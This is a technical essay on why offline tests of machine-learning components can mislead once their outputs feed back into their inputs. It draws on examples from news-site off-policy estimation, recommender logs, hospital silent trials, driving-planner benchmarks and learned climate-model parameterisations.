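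Suppose a news site fills its top slot with local news on 80% of visits and sport on 20%, choosing at random. In 1,000 visits, 800 readers see local news and 80 of them click, while 200 see sport and 40 click. The editors want to know what would happen if they reversed the proportions. Each local-news click gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each sport click a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so

V̂ = (80 × 0.25 + 40 × 4)/1,000 = 18%.

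The old policy's click rate was 12%, so the log supports the change. No reader has yet seen the new policy, and the same log can be used to score any other mix of the two. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) presents this as a fast and inexpensive way to simulate many A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to competing versions.

The estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for a live test of the new policy on 1,000 visits, so the site needs roughly four times as many logged visits for the same precision.

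The estimator requires the probabilities μ(a|x), which the site has if its software records them with each choice. It also requires overlap, meaning the old policy sometimes took each action the new one might take. If the old policy had displayed sport on only 1% of visits, about ten readers would have seen it, and each click from them would move the estimate by 8 points. If it had never displayed sport, the formula would still return an estimate of 2%, because it would count sport as earning no clicks.

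Evaluators often cap large weights to reduce noise, but this adds bias. With a cap of 2, the estimate for the news site falls from 18% to 10%, which makes the better policy appear worse than the old one. *Double Clipping* (2023) is one attempt to reduce the noise with less of this bias.

### Responses that are missing from the log

Even with known probabilities and overlap, the estimate can be wrong when the environment responds. The estimator reuses the 20% click rate for sport, which comes from readers who saw sport on one visit in five. Suppose that readers who see it on four visits in five get bored and click only 12% of the time. The new policy's click rate would then be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 12% = 11.6%, lower than the old policy's. The estimate of 18% might be right for the first few visits after the switch, but the log has no data from readers who had spent time under the new policy.

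If the site can link each reader's visits, the log may record some of the boredom, because a few readers will have seen sport several times in a row by chance. The evaluator can reweight whole sequences of visits by multiplying the ratios for each visit, but the weights grow very quickly as the sequences get longer. About a third of readers would see sport on five visits in a row under the new policy, while only one in 3,125 did under the old one, so each such sequence gets a weight of 4⁵ = 1,024.

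Even whole sequences don't capture how people respond to what the policy does across all users. For example, the site's reporters might write more sport once sport fills the top slot. In the advertising systems that *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) analyses, advertisers adjust their bids, and users become more or less willing to click as the quality of the ads changes. Because the log alone doesn't contain these responses, the paper proposes measuring each group's response in separate experiments, then combining the results in equations for the equilibrium.

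Another approach is to forecast the response from trends in the log. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that receives a reward of 10 a day for running or 8 for walking. Running wears out the motors, which lowers later rewards for both. If each day of running reduces later rewards by 5%, a robot that always runs receives only 7.7 on the sixth day, and by the eleventh its total is below that of a robot that always walks. But on any single day the reward for running is higher, so a method that treats the wear as background shift will always recommend running.

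From a log of a robot that mostly runs, estimates of how well walking would have performed fall from day to day, and extending that trend wrongly predicts that a walking robot will keep getting worse. Chandak and colleagues therefore reweight the log twice, once to estimate how well the new policy would have performed each day and again to estimate how its performance would change if the robot followed it. They report better forecasts than earlier methods in several test domains modelled on real applications. The method assumes that the next day's performance always depends in the same way on the current performance and the chosen policy. A response that starts only past a threshold the old policy never reached would break this assumption.

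### Why logs favour models like the one that made them

Most recommender logs are not random samples, because a deployed recommender displays a few items to many people and those items collect most of the ratings. A new model that ranks the same items highly will match many of the held-out ratings. A model that recommends an obscure film the user would have loved gets no credit, because the user never saw the film and left no rating. Testing on held-out ratings therefore partly measures how closely a new model's rankings match the old model's.

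Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, measured this effect on four public datasets: MovieLens and Netflix (films), Yahoo! (music) and Coat (simulated shopping for coats). The Yahoo! and Coat datasets include ratings of randomly selected items, which most logs lack. About 5,400 Yahoo! users also rated ten random songs each, and the 290 Coat users each rated 16 random coats as well as 24 they had picked themselves. These random sets provide a check because the old recommender had no influence on which items were in them.

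Their stratified method first estimates how likely the old system was to display each item, using the item's number of ratings because public datasets don't record this probability. It then separates the few most exposed items from the rest, scores each model on both groups, and averages the two scores, weighting each by its group's number of ratings. The score is nDCG, which is higher when items the user liked are nearer the top of the model's list.

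On MovieLens, the model BPR beat WMF by 0.373 to 0.369 in the standard held-out test. But BPR was ahead only on four very popular films, which had 1% of the test ratings, by 0.695 to 0.418. WMF led by 0.350 to 0.339 on the other 99% of ratings, and by 0.351 to 0.344 on the stratified score.

The name "Simpson's paradox" fits this result loosely. In the paper's medical example, one kidney-stone treatment worked better for both small and large stones, yet worse overall, because doctors gave it the harder cases. In the MovieLens result, by contrast, each model does better on one group, so which model is better overall depends on how much weight the four films deserve. Jadidinejad and colleagues argue that any reasonable evaluation should favor the model that does better on 99% of ratings, but MovieLens has no random ratings to test this.

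The Yahoo! data include a test on random songs, and the results support the argument. The model BPR scored higher than the model MF on the ordinary log, 0.270 to 0.266, but MF scored higher on the random songs, 0.172 to 0.169. MF also did better on the stratified score. The researchers then ranked 104 models with each method and compared the rankings with those from the random songs, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

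| Method applied to the ordinary log | τ on Yahoo! | τ on Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard held-out test | 0.622 | 0.202 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.644 | 0.225 |
| Stratified score | 0.710 | 0.283 |
| Less exposed items only | 0.722 | 0.509 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.622 means that the held-out test orders about 81% of pairs of models correctly, and stratification raises this to about 86%. On Coat the figures are only 60% and 64%, and ignoring the five most exposed coats works much better than stratification. Stratification also brought no significant improvement when the score covered only the top 10 or 20 songs, or the top 20 or 30 coats.

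Inverse-propensity weighting was not significantly better than the ordinary test on either dataset. Its guarantee requires known display probabilities, but here the probabilities were guessed from popularity and were the same for every user. A company that records its own display probabilities is better placed to use the method than researchers working from a public dataset.

Having people rate randomly chosen songs removes the old recommender's influence on which songs get rated, but a test that uses these ratings still holds the environment fixed. The ratings record what people thought of the songs before the new recommender could change what they listen to.

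### Silent running

Logged data can differ from live data for reasons unrelated to how people respond to the model. Silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, exposes these differences by giving the model live inputs and storing its outputs out of sight of anyone who could act on them. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, describe a system for running models inside the medical record software at Stanford Health Care. They used it to test 12 models, each predicting whether one component of a blood test will be outside the normal range.

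The researchers trained and first tested the models on orders from 2015 to 2021, sampling 2,000 a year for each type of test. From 11 January to 15 February 2023, the relevant models made predictions in the background whenever a clinician signed an order. The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal result a higher risk than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

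All 12 models scored lower in the silent trial than on past data. The drop ranged from 0.01 for calcium (0.80 to 0.79) to 0.08 for sodium (0.79 to 0.71) and averaged just under 0.05. Since the clinicians never saw the predictions, a feedback loop through the new models can't have caused these drops. Corbin and colleagues suggest that some records in the research database were not yet available when a doctor placed an order, that the translation between the two data sources was imperfect, and that the data had drifted. The share of abnormal sodium results, for instance, had risen from 12% to 17%.

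This makes the silent score a useful baseline for estimating how much of a later drop is due to feedback. Suppose the hospital starts displaying the sodium predictions and the AUROC drops to 0.68, which is 0.11 below the original test. Displaying the predictions can't explain 0.08 of that loss, because it was already present when no one could see them. The remaining 0.03 may be due to feedback or to background shift since the silent trial. The baseline also includes any influence of older software that doctors were already using.

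Feedback is plausible for these models because they are meant to discourage unnecessary tests. If doctors skip a test whose result is easy to predict, that result never enters the records. The remaining cases are harder, and the model's measured performance falls because doctors followed its advice, an effect the silent trial could not have revealed.

Other silent trials show that the gap can be large even without a feedback loop. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and it flagged every kidney as obstructed. The patients in the trial were younger, but adding their age and the affected kidney as inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting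 them raised the AUROC to 0.85.

Outcome rates can also shift. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports a silent trial in May and June 2020 in which 10.1% of chest X-ray exams were followed by deterioration within four days, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. If doctors had been acting on the model's warnings, the lower rate could easily have been mistaken for a benefit of the model.

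Re-extracting the data can separate the effects of time from those of problems in the data supply. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran a model for *C. difficile* infection silently on 26,864 hospital stays in Michigan, then rescored the same stays with data from the research database instead of the live feed. The AUROC was 0.778 for the year before the trial, 0.783 for the trial year with database records, and 0.767 for the trial year with the live feed. The change of year thus raised the AUROC by 0.005, and the live feed lowered it by 0.016.

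The total gap of 0.011 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.033 to 0.056, so it could be due to chance. How much of the decline is linked to the passage of time and how much to the live data feed also depends on the measure. The Brier score, a squared error for predicted probabilities, worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 between the years and then only to 0.189 with the live feed, so most of the decline on this measure came with the passage of time. A hospital that looked only at AUROC would have repaired its data feed and left the predicted risks badly calibrated.

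Hospitals still run silent trials. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital, where a model predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024 and clinicians could not see its predictions. A review summarised in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found no formal guidelines for such trials and large differences in how researchers conduct them and what they measure. A trial is much more useful for attribution if it stores the inputs as the model received them, which the comparison in Michigan required.

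### When a fixed test is enough

Fixed tests are cheap and safe. Cloud computing for the Stanford trial cost less than $300, although the hospital also needed engineers and data scientists. No patient's care depended on an untested model. Developers can also rerun a held-out test on every new version and reproduce any error while they fix it.

They also make comparisons more precise. Suppose two versions of a model disagree on 40 of 1,000 recorded cases, and the new version is right on 30 of those and the old one on 10. The new version is 2 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of 0.6 points because both versions were tested on the same cases. If each had been tested on its own 1,000 cases, with accuracies of 90% and 92%, the standard error would be 1.3 points and the same improvement could easily be chance. A coupled test loses some of this advantage once the two versions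 start to produce different environments.

A fixed test is enough if the outputs can't affect the inputs or outcomes, as with a weather forecast. It is also enough for small updates in an environment that responds weakly, because steering is small there. The same is true for questions that don't involve a response, such as whether a new version reads its image files correctly. Off-policy estimates are reliable when the log covers the actions in question and people would respond to them as they did before, as when a site changes the top story for a few visits rather than for months.

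To find out whether an environment responds weakly, the developer needs evidence from earlier deployments, an experiment, or knowledge of how people use the outputs.

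## The same component tested both ways in driving and climate models

A paired test runs one component twice, once in a fixed environment and once in a coupled one. If nothing else differs between the two runs, a failure that appears only in the coupled run comes from the interaction. Research on driving planners and climate models includes many such pairs, because both fields have simulators in which a bad component harms no one. The pairs are rarely perfect, because the scoring rule or the source of the scenes often changes along with the coupling, which makes it harder to tell what caused a difference in results.

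### How errors compound

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed what can happen when a learner trained to imitate an expert acts on its own. Suppose a planner copies a human driver and, in the situations in the human's recordings, makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. In replay a mistake doesn't affect the next input, so the expected number of mistakes in T steps is Tε, which is 1 when ε = 0.01 and T = 100.

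In a coupled run, a mistake takes the car somewhere the human never drove, and the training data may contain no example of getting back. In the worst case the planner never recovers, and its first mistake costs 1 at that step and at every later one. The chance that this mistake has happened by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding these chances over all the steps gives the expected cost:

Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] = T − (1 − ε)[1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ]/ε.

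With the same numbers, 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.366, so the expected number of mistakes is 100 − 99 × 0.634, or about 37. The same planner had one expected mistake in replay.

The gap between the replay and coupled costs widens as runs get longer. When mistakes are rare, the coupled cost of a run of T steps is about εT²/2, so doubling the run's length almost quadruples it. With ε = 0.001, the cost of a 100-step run is 0.1 in replay and 4.9 when coupled. For a 200-step run, the costs are 0.2 and 18.8. Ross and Bagnell proved that an imitator's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε if no step has a cost above 1.

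A replay test can therefore rank two planners in the wrong order. A planner that errs on 3% of steps but recovers at once has an expected cost of 3 in both tests. One that errs on 1% of steps and never recovers has a third of that expected cost in replay but 12 times as much when coupled. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned planners, describes this failure in cars that drift off their route after a small deviation. One remedy it lists comes from ChauffeurNet, a planner whose developers distorted the recorded paths during training to give it examples of recovery.

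### What responds in a driving test

The traditional fixed-environment score for a planner is displacement error, the average distance between its planned path and the path the human driver then took. A safe plan scores badly if the human chose a different safe path. A planner can also score well without seeing the road. About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular dataset, are simple straight driving, and a small network given only the car's own motion matched the best displacement errors.

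Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, proposed a test that keeps the real recordings but scores what the plan would lead to. The planner receives real sensor data up to one moment and commits itself to a path for the next four seconds. A simple vehicle model then moves the car along that path, while all other road users move as they did in the recording. The result is the PDM Score:

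PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12.

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area, so either failure brings the whole score to 0. TTC checks the safety margin to other vehicles and C checks comfort. EP ("ego progress") is the distance covered along the route as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover. A plan that passes every check but covers only 80% of that distance scores 11/12, or 92%. The researchers removed scenes that were too easy. A car that kept a constant speed and heading scored 79% before filtering and 22% after, while human drivers scored 95% on the filtered scenes.

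Two other tests feed the results of the planner's actions back to it. nuPlan is a simulator built on recorded traffic, in which the planner chooses a new path ten times a second. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or follow a fixed rule for keeping their distance. Bench2Drive uses CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated images, and tests the car on 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of traffic situation. Its Driving Score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that finishes the route but commits each of these offences once scores 42%.

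| Test | Does the car follow the plan? | Does the planner see the result? | Do other road users react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | No | No | No |
| NAVSIM | Yes, for 4 seconds | No | No |
| nuPlan, replayed traffic | Yes | Yes | No |
| nuPlan, reactive traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a fixed rule |
| Bench2Drive | Yes | Yes | Yes, as programmed |

nuPlan with replayed traffic is only partly coupled. The planner's errors return to it through the car's own position, but not through the behaviour of other drivers.

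### Which driving scores carry over

To check their PDM Score, Dauner and colleagues ran 151 planners (114 learned and 37 rule-based) through 396 nuPlan scenarios. They compared each planner's coupled score with its PDM Score and with an older open-loop score based on displacement. The PDM Score correlated better with the coupled score in all five families of planner. The displacement score favours learned planners because they imitate humans and so stay close to the human's path, but rule-based planners do well in nuPlan's coupled test.

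The agreement improved when the researchers cut the coupled run from 15 seconds to 4, which fits the compounding argument because errors have less time to build up. It also improved when the planner chose a new path twice a second instead of ten times, and as the horizon of the PDM Score increased from 2 seconds to 8. Switching from replayed to reactive traffic made little difference.

In these runs, the disagreement seems to come mostly from the planner's own motion feeding back into its inputs, with little contribution from other drivers. However, the reactive cars were simple and followed the centre of their lanes, and 15 seconds leaves little time for a reaction to spread through traffic. Two features of the comparison also make the tests more likely to agree. The PDM Score reimplements nuPlan's coupled score, so both tests measure much the same things. The planners also received the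 true positions of everything around them instead of camera images, so perception errors could not compound.

A comparison across separate benchmarks is a harder test for a fixed score. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for 15 planners, eight of which had complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. In the collision column below, higher scores mean fewer collisions.

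| Planner | PDM Score | Progress (EP) | No collision (NC) | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |

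The Spearman rank correlation between the PDM Score and the Driving Score is 0.90, and 25 of the 28 pairs of planners come in the same order on both benchmarks. Progress alone gives a correlation of 0.83, and the collision score alone gives only 0.45. All eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so this score barely separates them. A planner that crashed often would still presumably do badly on both benchmarks.

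Displacement error is a much worse predictor of the Driving Score. For seven planners with published figures, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two, where −1 would be ideal because lower error is better. The correlation calculated from their printed values is −0.14, and with so few planners neither figure is distinguishable from zero. VAD and Hydra-NeXt have almost the same displacement error, 0.91 and 0.92, but VAD completed 10% of its routes without an offence and Hydra-NeXt completed 48%.

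Two of the three inversions in the table involve SafeDrive, which has the best collision score but loses to VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt in the coupled test. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution. In their account, a car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in four seconds, but over a whole route it misses a green light, falls behind and collects penalties for slowness. This is plausible in general, but their data don't support it well for SafeDrive, which has a higher progress score than either planner that outscored it in the coupled test. The scoring protocol behind these eight results also reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the Driving Score.

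Eight planners are enough to show that the overall correlation is positive, but not to estimate its size precisely. A rough 95% interval for the 0.90 runs from 0.55 to 0.98. The intervals for progress (0.3 to 0.97) and collisions (−0.4 to 0.9) are too wide to tell whether progress is the better predictor. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for collisions rises from 0.45 to 0.67. Wang and colleagues also propose a shorter formula, NC × DAC × EP, whose correlation matches the full score's 0.90, but they chose it using the same eight planners, so it still needs testing on new ones.

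The study also relies on published results, and most papers report a single run even though the same planner's Driving Score can vary by about 5 points between runs. SparseDriveV2 and DriveSuprim are only 6 points apart, so the reversal in their ranking could be due to chance. Teams may also be more likely to publish on benchmarks where they do well. Wang and colleagues excluded methods whose published configurations differed between the two benchmarks, but they acknowledge that some differences in network or training data may remain. The comparison is therefore weaker than testing the same weights on both benchmarks.

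The coupled score also comes from simulation. Bench2Drive's images are computer graphics and its other drivers are programs, so the 0.90 relates one artificial test to another and is not evidence that either predicts crashes on real roads. The score also depends on the scoring rule. Hydra-NeXt gets 65.9 under CARLA's older protocol and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's.

### A learned component inside a climate model

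Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells, typically about 100 km wide. Thunderstorms are much smaller, so the model can't simulate them directly. It uses a parameterisation, a formula that estimates their combined effect on each column of air. A learned parameterisation replaces the formula with a component fitted to a finer simulation, one that resolves storms but costs too much to run for decades. The model then computes, for column i,

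dxᵢ/dt = gᵢ(x) + f(xᵢ; θ).

Here x is the state of the whole atmosphere and g is the known physics, such as the flow of air between columns. The learned component f takes the temperature and humidity of one column and returns rates of heating and moistening.

The model adds these rates to the state, so each output becomes part of the next input. If f predicts too much heating, the air rises faster and draws in moisture from neighbouring columns. At the next step, f receives a column that is too warm and too wet, possibly unlike any in its training data. This can't happen in an offline test, because every input column comes from the fine simulation.

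*Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics* (Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues, 2020) compared a neural network with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, after training both on the same 3 km simulation. On held-out data, the network explained more of the variation in heating at every altitude, although its global average was further off. The researchers then coupled each to a model with 200 km cells and ran ten-day forecasts. The run with the network crashed after about seven days, while the one with the forest finished.

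Before it crashed, the network's run forecast the 500-millibar height, a standard measure of large-scale weather, better than both the forest's run and a conventional model. A coupled test that ended after five days would therefore have favoured the network on this measure. The forest's run gradually dried out but didn't crash, probably because a forest's outputs are averages of training values and can't be more extreme than those values, whereas a network can extrapolate without limit. There was only one run of each, so the experiment shows that coupling can reverse an offline ranking but not how often it does.

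### Finding the modes that grow

The crash alone doesn't reveal whether the network was inaccurate or its interaction with the air was unstable. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, studied the interaction by linearising it. Near a given state of the atmosphere, a small disturbance u changes at the rate

du/dt = (A + M)u.

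The matrix A describes how the airflow changes the disturbance. M describes the component's response, and each of its entries is the rate at which one output changes with one input. An eigenvector of A + M is a mode, a pattern whose size changes over time as e^(λt), where λ is its eigenvalue. The mode grows if the real part of λ is positive.

An invented example shows why offline accuracy doesn't determine whether a mode grows. Let q be the excess humidity in a column and w the excess updraft, with time in days:

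dq/dt = −0.5q + w
dw/dt = −0.5w + mq

The updraft brings in moisture, which feeds storms, and their heating strengthens the updraft. The component's estimate of the strength of this response is m. The larger eigenvalue is −0.5 + √m, so disturbances die out if m is below 0.25 and grow if it is above. Suppose the true value is 0.2, and one component has learned 0.1 and another 0.3. On recorded data, both are wrong by 0.1q in every case, so their squared errors are identical. In the coupled system, disturbances shrink by about 17% a day with the first component and eventually double about every 15 days with the second.

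To analyse real networks, Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues combined M with a simplified model of gravity waves, the waves that rising and sinking air sends through the atmosphere. They calculated the growth rate and speed of each mode at many wavelengths. Growing modes that travelled faster than 5 metres per second were associated with crashes in coupled runs, but growing modes that stayed in place did not cause them.

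One network crashed its host model after six days. Its inputs included humidity high in the atmosphere, which correlates strongly with rain because storms carry water upwards. The network had apparently learned to predict storms from this humidity as if it caused them. This does little harm on recorded data, where humid air aloft usually accompanies a storm. In a coupled run, however, stray moisture at that height can make the network produce heating for a storm that isn't there. Removing both humidity and temperature at the upper levels eliminated the fast-growing modes from the analysis, but removing only one of them did not. A version trained without both inputs ran without crashing.

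The interaction is a convincing explanation here because earlier networks of this kind also simulated a single column accurately, then failed once their developers connected them to the full wind field.

The cause is less clear for a second network, trained on a different climate model. Removing the upper-level inputs didn't help, and the researchers suspect that an imperfect fit contributed. They still used the mode analysis to predict that giving the host model the network's average output over many randomly perturbed copies of each input would weaken the growing modes, with a sharp change at perturbations of around 16%. In 20 coupled runs, none with perturbations of 15% or less lasted beyond 21 days, while perturbations of 20% allowed longer runs. Poor fit and unstable interaction are compatible explanations for this network, because an error in what it learned can cause a crash by making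 a mode grow.

The linear analysis covers only the start of a failure. The researchers suspect that the growing waves push the simulated atmosphere to the edge of the training data, where the network has to extrapolate and its outputs run out of control.

### Larger and longer coupled runs

Later work has made crashes less of an obstacle. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) followed up a public competition in which about 700 teams tried to get the best offline score on climate model data. The researchers trained six network designs, five inspired by the winning teams and one from earlier research, each in five configurations with three random seeds. They then coupled all 90 models to the climate model that had produced the data. Several designs reproducibly gave stable runs, including with the full treatment of clouds that had often caused crashes before.

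One of the five configurations gave the networks extra inputs, such as the recent history of convection and the latitude. These inputs improved every design's offline score. In coupled runs, they reduced drift in one design but made another completely unstable. The upper-level humidity input from 2020 had a similar effect. An extra input adds information in both kinds of test, but in a coupled run it also adds a path by which the component's errors can return to it.

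The designs had very similar error patterns, both offline and when coupled. The coupled runs had too little water vapour over the tropics, and choosing the design with the best offline score would probably not have removed that bias. The host model was very coarse, with 384 columns for the whole planet. Its sea temperatures followed a fixed annual cycle, so the ocean could not respond to the component.

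Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, used finer cells of 80 km and compared their results with observations. Their component predicts how droplets, ice, rain and snow form in clouds. An earlier version had done well offline, explaining more than 74% of the variance, but no one had tested it in a climate model. To get a stable ten-year run, the researchers filtered the training data, added physical constraints, such as one against negative amounts of water, and repeatedly tested the component in the coupled model.

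Adding rare, extreme cases to the training data seemed helpful offline because it improved coverage of extremes, but adding too many made the component predict extremes too often and destabilised the coupled runs. The final version reproduced the observed climate about as well as the conventional scheme but did not reduce that scheme's long-term biases. Even ten stable years therefore do not imply a better climate model. Sarauer and colleagues also used coupled runs to choose the design, so the evidence of stability applies only to this component in this host model, and it would need to be tested again in another.

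In some cases the offline ranking carries over to coupled runs. *climt-paraformer* (2026) reports ten-year coupled runs, in an idealised atmosphere, of a network that also takes earlier states as inputs. The version with the longest memory did worse offline and worst when coupled. The versions differed mainly in memory length, a much smaller difference than that between a neural network and a random forest.

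### Training inside the loop

If coupled failures come from states missing from the training data, one remedy is to collect training data from states the component itself creates. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed this for imitation learning in 2011. The learner acts, and the expert then labels the states it reached.

Rasp (2019), in *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases*, adapted the idea to climate models. The coarse model with its learned component runs alongside a fine simulation, which is continually nudged towards the coarse model's state. The fine simulation can therefore supply the correct response to the conditions the component has produced, and the component trains on that response every few steps. If the component starts to predict absurd heating, the error becomes large and training corrects it before the run fails. Rasp tested this on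 Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere of 36 slow variables, each linked to ten fast ones. The component was first trained on a system with the wrong settings, and coupled training then brought the relationship it had learned close to the right one. Rasp says this toy model is probably too simple.

Running the fine simulation alongside a full climate model takes a lot of computation. Another approach is to calculate how a change in the weights would alter the later simulation, but this requires a differentiable host model. According to *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model* (2025), these difficulties are why most developers still train offline, and many components trained this way are never tested in a coupled run. The paper's solution is to train a cloud formula offline and then automatically retune the climate model around it. This can improve the coupled result, but it weakens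 the comparison between offline and coupled tests, because the climate model's settings change as well as the coupling.

*A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) describes a training method that doesn't need differentiable code. During a new simulation, the learned component corrects the model's state. Data assimilation then corrects the remaining error by adjusting the simulation to match observations. The two corrections together form the target for another round of offline training.

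A component trained in the loop with a simulator may have learned that simulator's faults, so a later coupled test in the same simulator is no longer independent evidence.

### Which fixed-environment scores predict coupled behaviour

Displacement error and explained variance are both weak predictors because they compare an output with a recorded answer and treat errors of equal size alike, whatever their consequences. A path one metre off towards an oncoming car gets the same displacement error as a path one metre off towards an empty lane. In the humidity example, an error that damps disturbances scores the same as an equally large one that amplifies them.

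Better predictors of closed-loop performance simulate part of the environment's response to an output. The PDM Score simulates the car's motion for four seconds and checks for collisions, and the mode analysis connects the network to a simple model of waves. Neither requires a full coupled run. But each assumes how the environment will respond, so it can miss failures that occur when the environment responds differently, such as when another driver brakes suddenly.

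Fixed scores also seem more reliable for comparing closely related components. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo report in which open-loop error predicted coupled failures well within one family of driving models but not across families. The *climt-paraformer* result fits this pattern. Related models probably make similar mistakes, so the one with fewer mistakes also makes fewer harmful ones. Relying on this too much is risky, because the extra inputs that Lin and colleagues tested changed the loop even though the design stayed the same.

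The loop repeats many more times in a climate run than in a driving run. A 15-second run in nuPlan has 150 planning steps, while one year in the climate model of Lin and colleagues has 26,280 steps of 20 minutes. A disturbance that grows by 0.1% per step would be 16% larger at the end of the driving run and, if nothing stopped it, about 250 billion times larger after the simulated year. A small instability may therefore hardly affect a driving score, but it can end a climate run. The average error over recorded cases does not reveal either effect.

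Researchers also know far more about how air responds than about how people do. A climate model calculates much of the response from the equations of fluid flow, so its coupled test has a physical basis, even if its grid cells are coarse. Driving simulators rely on assumptions about how other drivers behave, and those assumptions can determine the result. Simulated tests of household robots have the same problem. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) found that some methods that performed well with an unchanging simulated user created more work than they saved once the simulated user adapted to them.

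## Coupled tests with simulated people

No equation gives a shopper's response to a recommendation or a customer's reply to a chatbot. A coupled test of a recommender or an assistant therefore needs either real people or a user simulator, a program that stands in for them. Researchers usually simulate a recommender's users with a formula for choosing items and an assistant's users by prompting a language model to play them.

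### The parts of the test

*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Sun and colleagues, 2021) is a software package for simulating recommenders, and most coupled tests with simulated people have a similar structure. The user model holds each user's true preferences and a rule that turns them into choices. The item model holds the films, products or articles, and may include creators who make more of whatever users click. The component keeps its own estimate of each user's preferences, because a real recommender can't see the true ones. An update rule determines what the component learns from each choice and when it retrains.

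At each step, the component scores the items and shows every user a list. The users choose, and the component records their choices and updates itself. The program then calculates measures such as how similar the users' choices are.

In a test of an assistant, the simulated user gets a task instead of items, such as returning a pair of shoes. The assistant can look up and change orders in a database. The assistant's weights usually stay fixed, so the loop runs only through the conversation. Each reply affects the user's next message, which is the assistant's next input.

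### Control runs

Users with similar tastes would choose similar items without any recommender. To find out how much the feedback loop adds to that similarity, researchers rerun the test with the same simulated users and one part changed.

| Control run | What changes | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | The lists no longer depend on past choices | The effect of using past choices to recommend at all |
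| Ideal recommender | The lists follow users' true preferences | The effect of the component's errors about users |
| No retraining | The model stays as it was after its first training | The effect of retraining, including the benefit of more data |
| Retraining on random data | The model learns from responses to randomly chosen items | The effect of learning from its own recommendations |

Random outputs break the feedback loop, but they also make the recommendations worse, so a difference from the random run may come from recommending well rather than from feedback. Never retraining the model stops it from learning from its own influence, but also prevents all other learning. Retraining on random data avoids both problems because the model still learns and still makes personalised recommendations. This is practical in a simulation, where the program can collect simulated users' responses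 to random items without displaying them.

Comparisons are most precise when everything except the component being tested is identical. Lucherini and colleagues gave every recommender in a trial the same users, items and preferences, which a field experiment can't do.

### Do recommenders make users more alike?

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users and added ten new items at every step. Each item has a fixed value to each user, who knows about 98% of that value in advance. At each step, a user picks, from the items they haven't yet taken, the one with the highest product of known value and n^(−0.8), where n is the item's place in the list. To be chosen over the first item in the list, the tenth must therefore seem 6.3 times as valuable.

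Four recommenders ranked the items by popularity, by their attributes, by what a user's friends had chosen, or by matrix factorisation, which infers hidden tastes from patterns in past choices. A random and an ideal recommender served as controls. In one set-up, the models trained once after 50 start-up steps and then ran unchanged for 50 more. In the other, they retrained at every step after the first ten, for 90 steps. (The paper also mentions 1,000 steps, but each set-up adds up to 100.)

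Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar user, according to the recommender. They scored each pair with the Jaccard index, the number of items both users had taken divided by the number that at least one had taken. Two users with 20 items each and five in common score 5/35, or 0.14. The researchers then subtracted the score for users who received ideal recommendations.

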